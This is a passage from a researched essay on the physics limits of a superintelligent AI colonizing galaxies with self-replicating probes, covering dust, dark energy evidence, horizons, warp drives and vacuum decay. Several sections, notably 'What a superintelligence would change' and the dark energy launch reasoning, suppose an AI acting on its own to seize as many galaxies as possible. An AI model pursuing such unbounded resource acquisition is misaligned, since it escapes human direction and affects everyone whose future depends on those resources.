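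A fission rocket also cannot burn down to 30 grams, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel. If the reactor stopped working when 10 kilograms were left, the replicator would still be moving at more than a fifth of the speed of light. This could be solved by delivering 10 kilograms instead of 30 grams, but that would multiply the launch energy by about 330 and lengthen the launch period from half an hour to a week.

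Storing the fuel is a harder problem. The fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and half of any stock of tritium decays every 12 years, so none would be left after a million years. But tritium decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy. Bailer-Jones prefers that reaction for rockets anyway, because both of its products carry an electric charge and a magnetic nozzle can steer them. The fission rocket's uranium-235 doesn't decay into another usable fuel. Its half-life is about 700 million years, so a probe at half the speed of light would lose half its fuel roughly every 400 million light-years. The probe would have to carry a longer-lived material and turn it into fuel on arrival, or make shorter hops. An antimatter rocket would have to keep its fuel from touching ordinary matter for the whole journey.

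The version without a rocket avoids all this, but the expansion of space would slow the probe too little for most destinations. With Ord's parameters, a probe launched at 99% of c would still be moving at nearly 90% of c when it reached the median galaxy in its range. It would arrive slowly only at galaxies close to the limit of its range, and only after a very long time.

A magnetic sail might do better. A current in a superconducting loop creates a magnetic field that pushes against the charged particles in a galaxy's gas. Armstrong and Sandberg leave these sails out to keep their design conservative. Bailer-Jones reports that the sails could slow a craft significantly, but would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even with materials that do not yet exist. A sail that heavy is far too much for a five-kilogram probe, though it compares well with a rocket of 15 or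 35 tonnes.

### Dust

The other weak point is dust. At 99% of c, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can repair the damage from anything smaller and that anything larger destroys it. The expected number of launches per arrival is then

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. The exponent is the average number of fatal collisions on the way, and the chance of meeting none is e raised to minus that number. For a cross-section of 1 cm² and the longest journey, the exponent is about 3.4 and R is about 31, which they round up to 40. (Their text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the result needs gigaparsecs. Over megaparsecs, almost every probe would arrive.)

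Multiplying the cross-section by ten multiplies the exponent by ten, which raises R from 31 to about 700 trillion. If every galaxy needed that many antimatter probes, launching them would take about 5 billion years instead of a couple of hours.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It keeps the dust as dense as it is today, but the probe travels through a growing universe. If galaxies add no new dust, the existing grains spread out, and the average number of fatal collisions on the longest journey falls from 3.4 to about 1.2. On the other hand, there may be more dust than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The table shows how the two corrections compare for the longest journey at 99% of c:

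| Large-grained dust, as a share of the universe's total density | Cross-section | Launches per arrival, dust as dense as today | Launches per arrival, dust thinning with expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parts per million | 1 cm² | 31 | 3.4 |
| 2 parts per million | 10 cm² | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 230,000 |
| 10 parts per million | 1 cm² | 27 million | 480 |
| 10 parts per million | 10 cm² | about 10⁷⁴ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

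The lower dust figure comes from Petric, Telis and colleagues, in *A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust*. They pointed an X-ray telescope at a distant quasar, a very bright galactic core, and looked for the faint halo that intergalactic dust would scatter around it. They found none and concluded that grains about a micron in size make up less than 2 parts per million of the total density. Armstrong and Sandberg use this upper limit as if it were a measurement, which by itself would make their estimate of losses too high. But Corrales and Paerels (2012), in *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust*, found that the earlier team had overestimated how brightly dust scatters low-energy X-rays, and relaxed the limit to 10 parts per million.

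Astronomers have since found more evidence that the dust exists. McCleary, Huff and colleagues (2025), in *A Detection of Circumgalactic Dust at Megaparsec Scales with Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, measured how much the light of background galaxies dims and reddens as it passes nearer ones, and detected dust at least a megaparsec (3.3 million light-years) from the nearer galaxies' discs. The review *Interstellar dust production, destruction and effects of dust depletion in galaxies* (2025) concludes that some grains survive there, although hot gas should destroy them. *Exploring the Impact of Systematic Bias in Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2025) adopts a dust total of about 5 parts per million, based on an earlier measurement of the same kind.

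Supernovae offer another test, since dust should make distant ones look redder. Peterson, Brout and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining Intergalactic Dust with Supernova Color Evolution*, found that data from the Dark Energy Survey cannot distinguish between different amounts of dust, or even rule out that there is none. They expect the Roman Space Telescope, which launched in August 2026, to do much better.

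Even a precise total would not determine the risk to probes, because the grains that redden light are mostly much smaller than the ones that destroy spacecraft. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the number of dangerous grains by extending a formula for grain sizes in the Milky Way up to a centimetre. They note that most models stop near a micron, in which case there would be hardly any dangerous grains. *The optical constants and grain sizes of interstellar dust* (2025) used X-rays from an exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst to measure grains in the Milky Way. The best fit had a maximum grain size of about a quarter of a micron, but the method could detect little about grains larger than a micron. The number of dangerous grains, which matters most for this design, is therefore poorly known even in our own galaxy.

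### Can a probe be that thin?

The assumed cross-section of 1 cm² is as doubtful as the assumptions about dust. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe only has to fold up that tightly while it coasts. But a five-kilogram probe as dense as water would then be 50 metres long, and 35 tonnes of solid uranium would make a rod 18 kilometres long. The same uranium in a ten-metre rod would have a cross-section of about 1,800 cm², and without a shield almost none of the probes would survive the longest journeys, even at 50% of c. A heavy craft could carry a thick shield and survive an impact more powerful than a grenade blast, so its losses would depend on engineering that the formula leaves out.

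Bailer-Jones agrees that interstellar craft should be long and thin, and cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft at 5% to 10% of c from all but the largest grains. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper on how alien debris might survive on the Moon, reports that shielding adds little mass below about 20% of c, but the damage studies it cites only cover speeds up to 50% of c. Even a modest shield is heavy for a very small craft. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a craft one centimetre wide would need tens of grams of protection at 20% of c, which is about the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's entire replicator. At 99% of c, each grain would hit with about 300 times as much energy as at 20%.

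Most of this work concerns trips through the dusty gas of the Milky Way to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) calculates that a disc-shaped probe flying edge-on at 20% of c would hit a grain every 3.2 seconds on average. Intergalactic space is much emptier. Given the limit of 2 parts per million for large-grained dust, a probe travelling 13 billion light-years would meet at most about 20 times as much of that dust as it would meet dust of all kinds on the 4-light-year trip to Proxima. The worst part of the journey may be leaving the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching from the Sun might not be feasible, and suggest staging posts a few kiloparsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the galaxy.

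They also warn that with ten times as much large-grained dust, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. But by their own formula, 40 launches per galaxy would still be enough to reach the roughly 11 million galaxies within about 1.4 billion light-years, even with that much dust.

Stops would help even more. On a direct flight with an average of 34 fatal collisions, one probe in 700 trillion arrives. If stops divide the route into ten equal legs, each leg averages 3.4 fatal collisions and needs about 31 launches for one probe to survive. That survivor builds the next 31 probes from local material, so the whole route takes about 310 launches. Re-accelerating probes would therefore travel further than coasting ones and cope far better with dust, provided that the replicators work reliably at every stop.

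### What a superintelligence would change

A superintelligent AI could plausibly improve every part of the design that depends on engineering, with lighter replicators, better shields, more efficient rockets, and launchers that nobody yet knows how to build. Since even a million years of delay would put only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach, it could also send test probes out of the Milky Way first, count the dust grains they hit, and redesign the next batch. It could not test a full billion-year flight before launching, so some faults might appear only when probes failed to report back.

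A superintelligence could not change the energy in a kilogram of uranium, the force of a collision at a given speed, or the momentum that a coasting probe loses as the universe expands. It would have to work around these limits, for example by choosing a different fuel or stopping more often.

Extra speed brings diminishing returns as a probe approaches the speed of light. For a re-accelerating probe, going from 10% to 50% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by 125, and going from 50% to 99% multiplies it by almost 8. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 3% more galaxies, but it multiplies the launch energy and the force of each dust impact by 3.5.

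## Could dark energy change and remove the limit?

All the distances so far assume that dark energy's density never changes. Since 2024, surveys of galaxies and exploding stars have found hints that it is weakening. If dark energy faded away completely, there would be no event horizon. But the evidence is too weak to count as a discovery, and it concerns the past, while the horizon depends on how the universe expands in the far future.

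### When a horizon exists

A universe that expands forever has an event horizon only if the total comoving distance light can travel, the integral of c dt/a(t) over all future time, is finite. Light covers a finite distance by any given date, so whether a horizon exists depends entirely on how the universe expands at very late times. Even a trillion years of acceleration would not create a horizon if the acceleration then stopped permanently.

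Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number, w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is constant, the energy density changes in proportion to a^(−3(1+w)) as space expands. Matter has w = 0, and a cosmological constant has w = −1. Anything with a negative w thins out more slowly than matter, so it eventually dominates the expansion. For w above −1, the expansion equation then gives

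$$a(t)\propto t^{\,n},\qquad n=\frac{2}{3(1+w)}$$

Since a horizon exists only when n is greater than 1, w has to be below −1/3.

If w = −0.9, n is 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and there is a horizon. Its radius comes from the same integral as before, with dark energy now thinning slowly:

$$r_h=\frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^1\frac{dx}{\sqrt{\Omega_m x^3+\Omega_{DE}\,x^{3(1+w)}}}$$

With Ord's other parameters unchanged, this gives 19.4 billion light-years instead of 16.5 billion. If w = −0.2, n is 2/2.4, or about 0.83, and there is no horizon. Light's reach grows without limit, but only as the sixth root of time, so doubling the distance takes 64 times as long. At exactly w = −1/3, the universe expands at a steady speed, as the rope does in the case of the ant on the rubber rope, and the ant always reaches the end.

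| Constant w | Late expansion | Greatest reach of light leaving now | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | a grows as t^0.83 | no limit | no limit |
| −0.9 | a grows as t^6.7 | 19.4 billion light-years | 33 billion |
| −1 (ΛCDM) | exponential | 16.5 billion light-years | 20 billion |
| −1.1 | a becomes infinite in about 114 billion years | 14.3 billion light-years | 13 billion |

### Other futures

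The last row of the table describes a universe that ends in a Big Rip. Dark energy with w below −1, which cosmologists call phantom dark energy, becomes denser as space expands, and the scale factor becomes infinite at a finite date. With w = −1.1, light would still get 87% as far as in ΛCDM, because it covers most of that distance long before the end. The greater loss would be close to home, because a Big Rip pulls apart even gravitationally bound groups of galaxies, along with the galaxies themselves, planets and finally atoms.

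If dark energy faded, matter would dominate the expansion again and the scale factor a would grow as t^(2/3). The comoving distance light can travel would then grow without limit as the cube root of time, so light would take eight times as long to travel twice as far. A coasting probe would still have a limit. Once it is moving much slower than light, its speed relative to the galaxies around it falls as 1/a and its comoving speed falls as 1/a², which is proportional to 1/t^(4/3). The integral of 1/t^(4/3) is finite, so the probe would approach a final comoving position and never pass it. Only a probe that kept re-accelerating could cover an unlimited comoving distance.

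The universe could also stop expanding and collapse. Light could then travel only until the end, and the comoving distance it covers may be less or more than the ΛCDM horizon. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026), a review of the case for and against a cosmological constant, describes a flat universe in which dark energy has a constant negative density (Ωₘ = 1.3, Ω_Λ = −0.3). With today's expansion rate, it would collapse about 46 billion years from now, but light leaving today would first cover about 53 billion comoving light-years, three times the ΛCDM limit. Light gets that far because space never becomes much larger than it is now, and in the second half of the universe's life it shrinks, so light covers comoving distance faster and faster. The example is only an illustration, since such a universe would now be younger than the oldest known stars.

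### What the surveys have found

The evidence that dark energy is changing comes from comparing distances measured in different ways. One method uses sound waves that travelled through the hot gas of the early universe. They left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light-years apart, at today's scale, than a little nearer or farther. Astronomers know this separation, so they can use its apparent size at each redshift to calculate how far away the galaxies are. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures the redshifts. It has 5,000 fibres that small robots point at individual galaxies, as Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains.

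A second method uses type Ia supernovae. These exploding white dwarf stars all have nearly the same true brightness, so the ones that look fainter are farther away. A third method uses the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, to determine what the early universe contained.

To look for change, most teams fit the data with

$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

Here w₀ is the value of w today and wₐ describes how w has varied. ΛCDM corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. DESI's March 2025 release used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from three years of observations. Combined with data on the microwave background and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, it gave w₀ = −0.752 ± 0.057 and wₐ of about −0.86. In this fit, the density of dark energy rose until a few billion years ago and has been falling since.

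Physicists express the strength of such a result in standard deviations, σ. If ΛCDM were true, chance would produce a 3σ deviation about once in 370 tries and a 5σ deviation, the usual threshold for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million. The DESI release combined with only the microwave background gave 3.1σ. Adding supernovae gave 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue, according to *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026).

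Two later developments weakened the case. Combining supernova data from many telescopes requires a common brightness scale, and small errors in that scale can look like changes in dark energy. Two teams revised their calibrations and their treatment of the galaxies where the supernovae exploded. Lahav and Shah report that the revisions cut the strongest results from 3.8–4.2σ to 3.2–3.4σ.

The other development came from DESI itself. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) studied light from distant quasars, some of which had been absorbed at particular wavelengths by hydrogen gas along the way. They compared the apparent pattern of the gas along the line of sight with the pattern across it. The relation between the two depends on how the universe was expanding about 11 billion years ago. The measurement agrees very well with the ΛCDM prediction and is about 2σ from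 the evolving model's prediction. When it is included, the preference for evolving dark energy is 2.7σ for DESI and the microwave background combined, and 3.2σ when the recalibrated supernovae are added.

The Dark Energy Survey, which photographed an eighth of the sky from Chile between 2013 and 2019, has also published its final results, as Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported in November. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,623 of the survey's own supernovae with the sound-wave ruler, the clustering of about 9 million galaxies, and the slight distortion of 140 million galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. By themselves, the survey's data differ from ΛCDM by 2.2σ. Adding DESI raises this to 2.3σ, and adding the microwave background raises it to 3.0σ.

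Abbott and colleagues also left out each kind of data in turn. The deviation stayed between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, always in the same direction, and was 2.6σ without the supernova data. So a mistake in supernova calibration could not account for all of it.

In September 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported more support from a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built this catalogue by merging two that cosmologists already used, Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey's. Merging them improves the statistics and makes the treatment of the data more consistent, but it does not provide independent confirmation. A month later, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) added a newer kind of evidence, from 11 quasars whose light reaches Earth by several routes around a foreground galaxy. Cosmologists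 can calculate distances from the delays between the routes. Combined with data from other lensing galaxies, DESI and the recalibrated supernovae, these distances disfavour w = −1 at 2.3σ to 2.5σ.

| Data | Preference for evolving dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI (2025) and microwave background | 3.1σ |
| The same, with original supernova catalogues | 2.8σ to 4.2σ |
| The same, with recalibrated supernovae | 3.2σ to 3.4σ |
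| DESI with the new quasar measurement (2026) and microwave background | 2.7σ |
| The same, with recalibrated supernovae | 3.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI and microwave background | 3.0σ |
| Lensed quasars, DESI and recalibrated supernovae | 2.3σ to 2.5σ |

The rows share much of their data, so they do not add up to a stronger result than any one of them.

### How strong is the case?

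ΛCDM fits the sound-wave ruler, the supernovae and the microwave background well separately, but each fit gives a different figure for the amount of matter in the universe. The discrepancies are small. DESI's distances are about 2% shorter than ΛCDM predicts from the microwave background, and distances to nearby supernovae are about 2% longer. An undiscovered error in one data set, plus some chance fluctuations in the others, could produce the whole signal.

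The cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks something like this has happened. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, he says that the DESI team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. Those odds roughly match the 4.2σ result from before the recalibration. At 3.2σ, they are about 1 in 700. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, tells Schilling that she is "very convinced" by the DESI result.

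One reason to doubt the signal is that it may depend on a few measurements. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites analyses in which leaving out two of DESI's galaxy samples restores agreement with ΛCDM. It also notes that DESI repeats the same test with every release, which makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. The paper uses an e-value, which works like the payout on a bet against ΛCDM. If ΛCDM is true, a payout of 20 or more should happen at most 5% of the time. The 2025 release reaches 20, but averaging it with the first release gives only 17.5.

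The evolving model also has two more adjustable numbers than ΛCDM, so it should fit somewhat better even if dark energy is constant. Bayesian methods penalise this extra freedom. Lahav and Shah cite a Bayesian calculation that gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy. For a similar set of data, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) cites one that gives almost exactly even odds. Neither result would justify much confidence that dark energy is evolving.

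The best argument against ΛCDM from outside these distance measurements comes from neutrinos. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts. If ΛCDM is true, the microwave background and DESI data together require a total below 0.048. Evolving dark energy raises this upper limit to 0.129, which removes the conflict. But it does little to resolve the disagreement between different measurements of today's expansion rate. Lahav and Shah judge the case for evolving dark energy "Not Proven", a verdict used in Scottish law.

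### Has the acceleration already stopped?

In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul argued more radically that the expansion is no longer accelerating. They found that younger stars produce supernovae that look fainter after the standard corrections. Distant supernovae date from a younger universe, so on average they come from younger stars. They would therefore look too faint, and astronomers would overestimate their distances. The faintness of distant supernovae was the original evidence for acceleration in 1998, so correcting for age would weaken that evidence. The Yonsei team found that the correction made the present acceleration disappear.

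In 2026 a group at the University of Southampton published a rebuttal. Two of its members, Phil Wiseman and Mark Sullivan, call the claim a false alarm in Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026). Standard analyses already adjust for the mass of the galaxy where each supernova exploded. Massive galaxies tend to contain older stars, so this adjustment should remove part of any age effect, and a further correction for age risks correcting for the same effect twice. The Yonsei team stands by its result and says a follow-up study supports it.

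The rebuttal looks stronger. Lahav and Shah conclude that a detailed analysis of the data does not support the large age effect, citing the Southampton paper and a separate study of nearly 7,000 host galaxies. They and the two Southampton researchers belong to the Dark Energy Survey, whose supernovae are at issue, so they are not neutral. But the sound-wave ruler and the microwave background also provide evidence for dark energy without using supernovae.

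DESI's distances alone are less informative about whether the expansion is accelerating now, because they fit a range of combinations of w₀ and wₐ. *ΛCDM: The path forward* (2025) works out an extreme case, in which dark energy rose to a sharp peak and has since faded so much that the expansion is no longer accelerating.

Even if the Yonsei team were right, there could still be a horizon, because the expansion could start accelerating again. Proof that the expansion is accelerating today would not show that it will always accelerate.

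### Why the past does not settle the future

The formula with w₀ and wₐ describes the past compactly but was not designed to predict the future. As a increases, the term wₐ(1 − a) grows in magnitude without limit. If wₐ is negative, w eventually becomes large and positive, and dark energy disappears. If wₐ is positive, w falls without limit and the universe ends in a Big Rip. Dark energy can remain constant only if wₐ is exactly zero.

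The size of wₐ therefore hardly affects whether a horizon exists. Suppose w₀ = −1 and wₐ = −0.01, which no planned survey could distinguish from ΛCDM. Acceleration would continue until cosmic distances were about 68 times their present size, roughly 90 billion years from now, and would then stop for good, so there would be no horizon. The error bars on wₐ from the Dark Energy Survey alone run from about −1.0 to +0.2, so they include universes with no horizon, with a Big Rip, and with the familiar limit of 16.5 billion light-years.

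Lahav and Shah extend the formula into the future with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85, close to the 2025 DESI fit. They find that matter takes over again in about 6 billion years and that dark energy becomes "a minor speed bump in cosmic history". With their values, the expansion starts to slow down at roughly that time, but dark energy would still outweigh matter until about 60 billion years from now.

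The table compares how far light leaving today would get in that universe and in ΛCDM, using Ord's figures for the present expansion rate and the amount of matter:

| Time after departure | Reach in ΛCDM (billion light-years) | Reach if dark energy fades (billion light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 30 billion years | 13.6 | 16.2 |
| 100 billion years | 16.4 | 34 |
| 1 trillion years | 16.5 | 126 |

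After a trillion years, light would have covered about 440 times the volume of the affectable universe, and the smallest stars would still be shining. A probe launched at half the speed of light and left to coast would eventually reach about 21 billion light-years instead of 4.3 billion.

These figures follow from the formula, but there are good reasons not to treat them as a forecast. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) calls the formula's future "odd asymptotic behavior" and looks for physical models that match the formula's past but avoid that future. *The path forward* notes that, if the fit were literally true, we would be living at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared.

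The fit also has w below −1 in the past, which the simplest physical theories of changing dark energy do not allow. In these theories, called quintessence, dark energy is a field that slowly moves towards its lowest energy, and the value of that lowest energy determines the long-term future. If it is above zero, the remaining energy acts as a cosmological constant, so acceleration continues and there is a horizon, larger than the ΛCDM one because the constant is smaller. If it is exactly zero, dark energy fades away and there is no horizon. If it is below zero, the universe eventually collapses.

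Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model of this kind to DESI, microwave background and supernova data. Such models fit the combined data well without w ever falling below −1, and the probability of a valley floor below zero was 93.8%. But Lahav and Shah say that the universe will not collapse unless some new physics emerges. The disagreement comes mostly from their models, not the observations. The formula Lahav and Shah extend lets dark energy shrink towards zero but never become negative, while Gialamas's model allows negative values. The field has not yet reached the floor, so nobody has observed how deep it is, and the 93.8% depends partly on which floors Gialamas treated as plausible before looking at the data.

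In *holographic* models, the density of dark energy depends on the size of the event horizon, so these models assume a horizon from the start. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) tests one of them against current data. A good fit would therefore not be independent evidence that a horizon exists.

If w is constant but not exactly −1, the horizon would probably move only a little. DESI, the microwave background and supernovae together give w = −0.971 ± 0.021, which would move it from 16.5 to about 17.3 billion light-years. A value this close to −1 is weaker evidence for a cosmological constant than it seems, because the microwave background fixes the distance to the early universe so precisely that w must have averaged about −1 since then, even if it has changed. But measurements that leave out the microwave background also give an average near −1, which is harder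 to explain as a coincidence.

Better data should settle whether dark energy has changed. DESI has recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, with follow-up from other telescopes, should collect about a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have observed so far. Lahav and Shah expect that three years of Rubin data would probably be enough to detect a change at 5σ if the best-fit values stay where they are. Such a detection would rule out the simple cosmological constant that the 16.5-billion-light-year limit is based on, but choosing between the remaining futures would require a physical theory of what dark energy is.

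An AI that wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible would not need that theory before launching its probes. For the first 10 billion years, light gets almost equally far in both universes in the table. Leaving early loses nothing if dark energy fades away, but every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach if there is a horizon. The AI would therefore have reason to set out as though the limit were real, and it could keep measuring the expansion on the way.

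## Could a superintelligence beat the horizon or hold its domain together?

The expansion of space creates an event horizon, which limits the number of galaxies that an AI could ever reach, even if it set out at once. Expansion would also start to cut its colonies off from one another long before its probes came near that limit. There is no known physical way for a superintelligence to overcome the horizon, but it would have some ways to keep part of its domain together.

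### Warp drives and wormholes

No ship can overtake a beam of light beside it, but general relativity allows space itself to change shape. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a theoretical warp drive that would use this. Space would contract in front of a bubble and expand behind it, which could carry a ship inside the bubble at any speed. The ship would still never outrun light inside the bubble.

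Alcubierre first chose a shape for space, then used Einstein's equations to find the matter and energy that would produce it. The result includes negative energy, meaning that some regions would hold less energy than empty space. For a bubble on a scale of 100 metres moving at the speed of light, *Quantum-gravity-inspired Alcubierre warp-drive geometries* (2026) puts the peak at about 3.7 × 10³⁷ joules of negative energy per cubic metre. In magnitude, that is about 1,800 times the energy density of an atomic nucleus. The same formula gives a total of roughly minus three Jupiter masses for the whole bubble.

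Quantum theory permits traces of negative energy but limits how much can exist and for how long. Several recent papers have tried to avoid this problem by proposing warp drives that supposedly need only positive energy. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) review these designs in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* and reject them. A common mistake is to check for negative energy using only one convenient family of observers, when no observer should measure any. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) recalculates the energy of the best-known design, by Erik Lentz, and finds that some of it is negative even for that family. Barzegar and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an Alcubierre bubble was unstable and collapsed even when it moved more slowly than light.

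Lobo (2026), in *Intrinsic spatial-strain shortcuts in general relativity*, analyses a fixed corridor instead of a moving bubble. Space in the corridor is shorter lengthwise and wider crosswise, so its volume stays the same. Light sent down the middle arrives earlier than it would through ordinary space. But Lobo proves that every finite corridor of this type breaks the null energy condition somewhere. For a simple fluid, this condition requires that density plus pressure not be negative. *Modave lectures on energy conditions in quantum field theory and semi-classical gravity* (2026) describes it as the weakest of the classical energy conditions. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, it would not help to build a corridor, because its pressure is exactly minus its density and the sum is zero. Dark energy would break the condition only if it were phantom, with w below −1.

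Holding open a wormhole, a tunnel between distant places, takes matter that breaks the same condition. A theorem in *Achronal averaged null energy condition* (2007) rules out wormholes between separate regions if the energy averaged along the fastest possible light paths is never negative. It does not exclude wormholes longer than the outside route, but these would be useless as shortcuts. *Inaccessibility of traversable wormholes* (2022) considers spherical wormholes that form in a finite time and finds none that a traveller could pass through, though less symmetrical ones remain to be checked.

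None of these results proves that faster-than-light travel is impossible, because quantum effects do break the energy conditions on small scales, and a superintelligence might learn to produce negative energy in bulk. But it would still face a more basic obstacle. Everett and Roman point out in *A Superluminal Subway* that light sent forward from a ship in a faster-than-light bubble never reaches the bubble's front edge. The light gets as far as a layer in the wall and is then carried along with the bubble. The crew therefore cannot create the bubble or steer it, so someone would have to prepare the route in advance.

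The same reasoning applies to the horizon. Nothing done on Earth today can change the shape of space outside its future light cone, which never extends beyond the horizon. A probe would have to reach a galaxy 17 billion light-years away by ordinary means before it could prepare a route there or put the far end of a wormhole in place, and that is impossible. Even an AI with unlimited negative energy would have to stop at the horizon, unless it found a route that someone else had begun long ago. The only other way past the horizon would be a signal that travels faster than light through ordinary space, which would overturn relativity.

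A prepared route could still speed up journeys home. In a design by the physicist Sergei Krasnikov, a ship travels to a star at just under the speed of light, leaving a tube of altered space along its path. The tube doesn't shorten the outward trip, but the ship can return through it and arrive home almost as soon as it left, by the clocks there. Such tubes could in principle keep distant colonies in touch. Everett and Roman calculate that a tube would need a very large amount of negative energy in extremely thin layers, and conclude that probably nobody could build one. Two tubes side by side, running in opposite directions, would also make a time machine.

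### Dark energy and vacuum decay

An AI might try to stop the expansion from accelerating instead of outrunning it. No known process acts on dark energy if it is a cosmological constant, which is a fixed property of space. If it is a field that changes naturally, an AI might be able to manipulate it, but nobody knows how. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think such a change is unlikely to be possible and note that it would have to start in one place and would probably spread no faster than light. The edge of the changed region would then be crossing space whose expansion is still accelerating, so it would approach the same horizon as any other signal. Switching off the acceleration inside that region might help an AI's colonies stay in contact, but the energy released could also destroy them. Dark energy makes up more than two-thirds of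 the energy in the universe, so even a slight change could release an enormous amount of ordinary energy.

Sandberg and colleagues compare the possible damage to vacuum decay, the fastest-spreading disaster that physicists have imagined. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, could settle into a lower state, much as a ball resting in a dip on a hillside could end up in the valley. If a quantum fluctuation moved a tiny region into that state, the energy released would drive the region's wall outwards, almost immediately at close to the speed of light. Inside, particles would have different masses and ordinary atoms could not survive. There would be almost no warning, because the wall would arrive just behind its own light.

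If the standard theory of particles holds at very high energies, the expected wait for vacuum decay is vastly longer than the age of the universe. Triggering it deliberately also looks hard. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had been colliding for billions of years at higher energies than any particle accelerator could reach, without setting off a decay. This suggests that accelerators are safe, but it does not cover every machine that a superintelligence might design to trigger one.

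A bubble of decayed vacuum that started on Earth today would eventually destroy all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. It would destroy no galaxies beyond that, because its wall could not outrun light. For the same reason, a bubble that started today more than 16.5 billion light-years away would never reach Earth. Vacuum decay would be useless to an AI that wanted resources, since it would destroy them. It would also reach only about 3% more galaxies than probes that kept re-accelerating to 99% of the speed of light.

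### How much of the domain could still signal home?

Reaching a galaxy is easier than reaching it and reporting back. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates the difference by treating the horizon radius, D, as the total comoving distance available. Anything that takes time reduces that total by the distance light could have covered in the same time.

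Suppose a front moves outwards at a steady fraction v of the speed of light, because its probes keep stopping and re-accelerating. By the time it founds a colony at comoving distance R, light could have covered R/v. A signal from the colony to the home galaxy uses up another R. The most distant colony that can still signal home is the one that spends the whole budget:

$$\frac{R}{v}+R=D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{vD}{1+v}$$

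The front itself ends at a radius of vD, so the share of the final domain's volume that can signal home is

$$\left(\frac{vD/(1+v)}{vD}\right)^3=\frac{1}{(1+v)^3}$$

The horizon radius cancels out, so the share depends only on the front's speed, v. It is exactly half when 1 + v is the cube root of 2, or v ≈ 0.26, and falls to one-eighth as v approaches 1. Getting a reply back to the colony adds a third trip, which changes the share to 1/(1 + 2v)³.

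| Speed of front | Final radius (billion light-years) | Radius that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 1.65 | 1.5 | 75% | 58% |
| 26% of c | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 50% of c | 8.25 | 5.5 | 30% | 13% |
| 80% of c | 13.2 | 7.3 | 17% | 6% |
| 99% of c | 16.3 | 8.2 | 13% | 4% |

Faster expansion increases the number of colonized galaxies that could signal home, from about 740 million at 50% of the speed of light to about 2.5 billion at 99%. Their share of all colonized galaxies falls, however, because the number that couldn't signal home grows even faster.

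Orders can travel outwards for much longer than reports can travel back. A message that leaves home ten billion years from now can still reach colonies up to about 9.1 billion light-years away, including many that could never answer. Colonies in neighbouring galaxies can also stay in touch far longer than colonies at opposite ends of the domain. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away. With Ord's horizon radius, Olson's formula gives a limit of about 2,750 one-way messages between NGC 300 and the Milky Way, each a response to the one before. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the limit is about 70.

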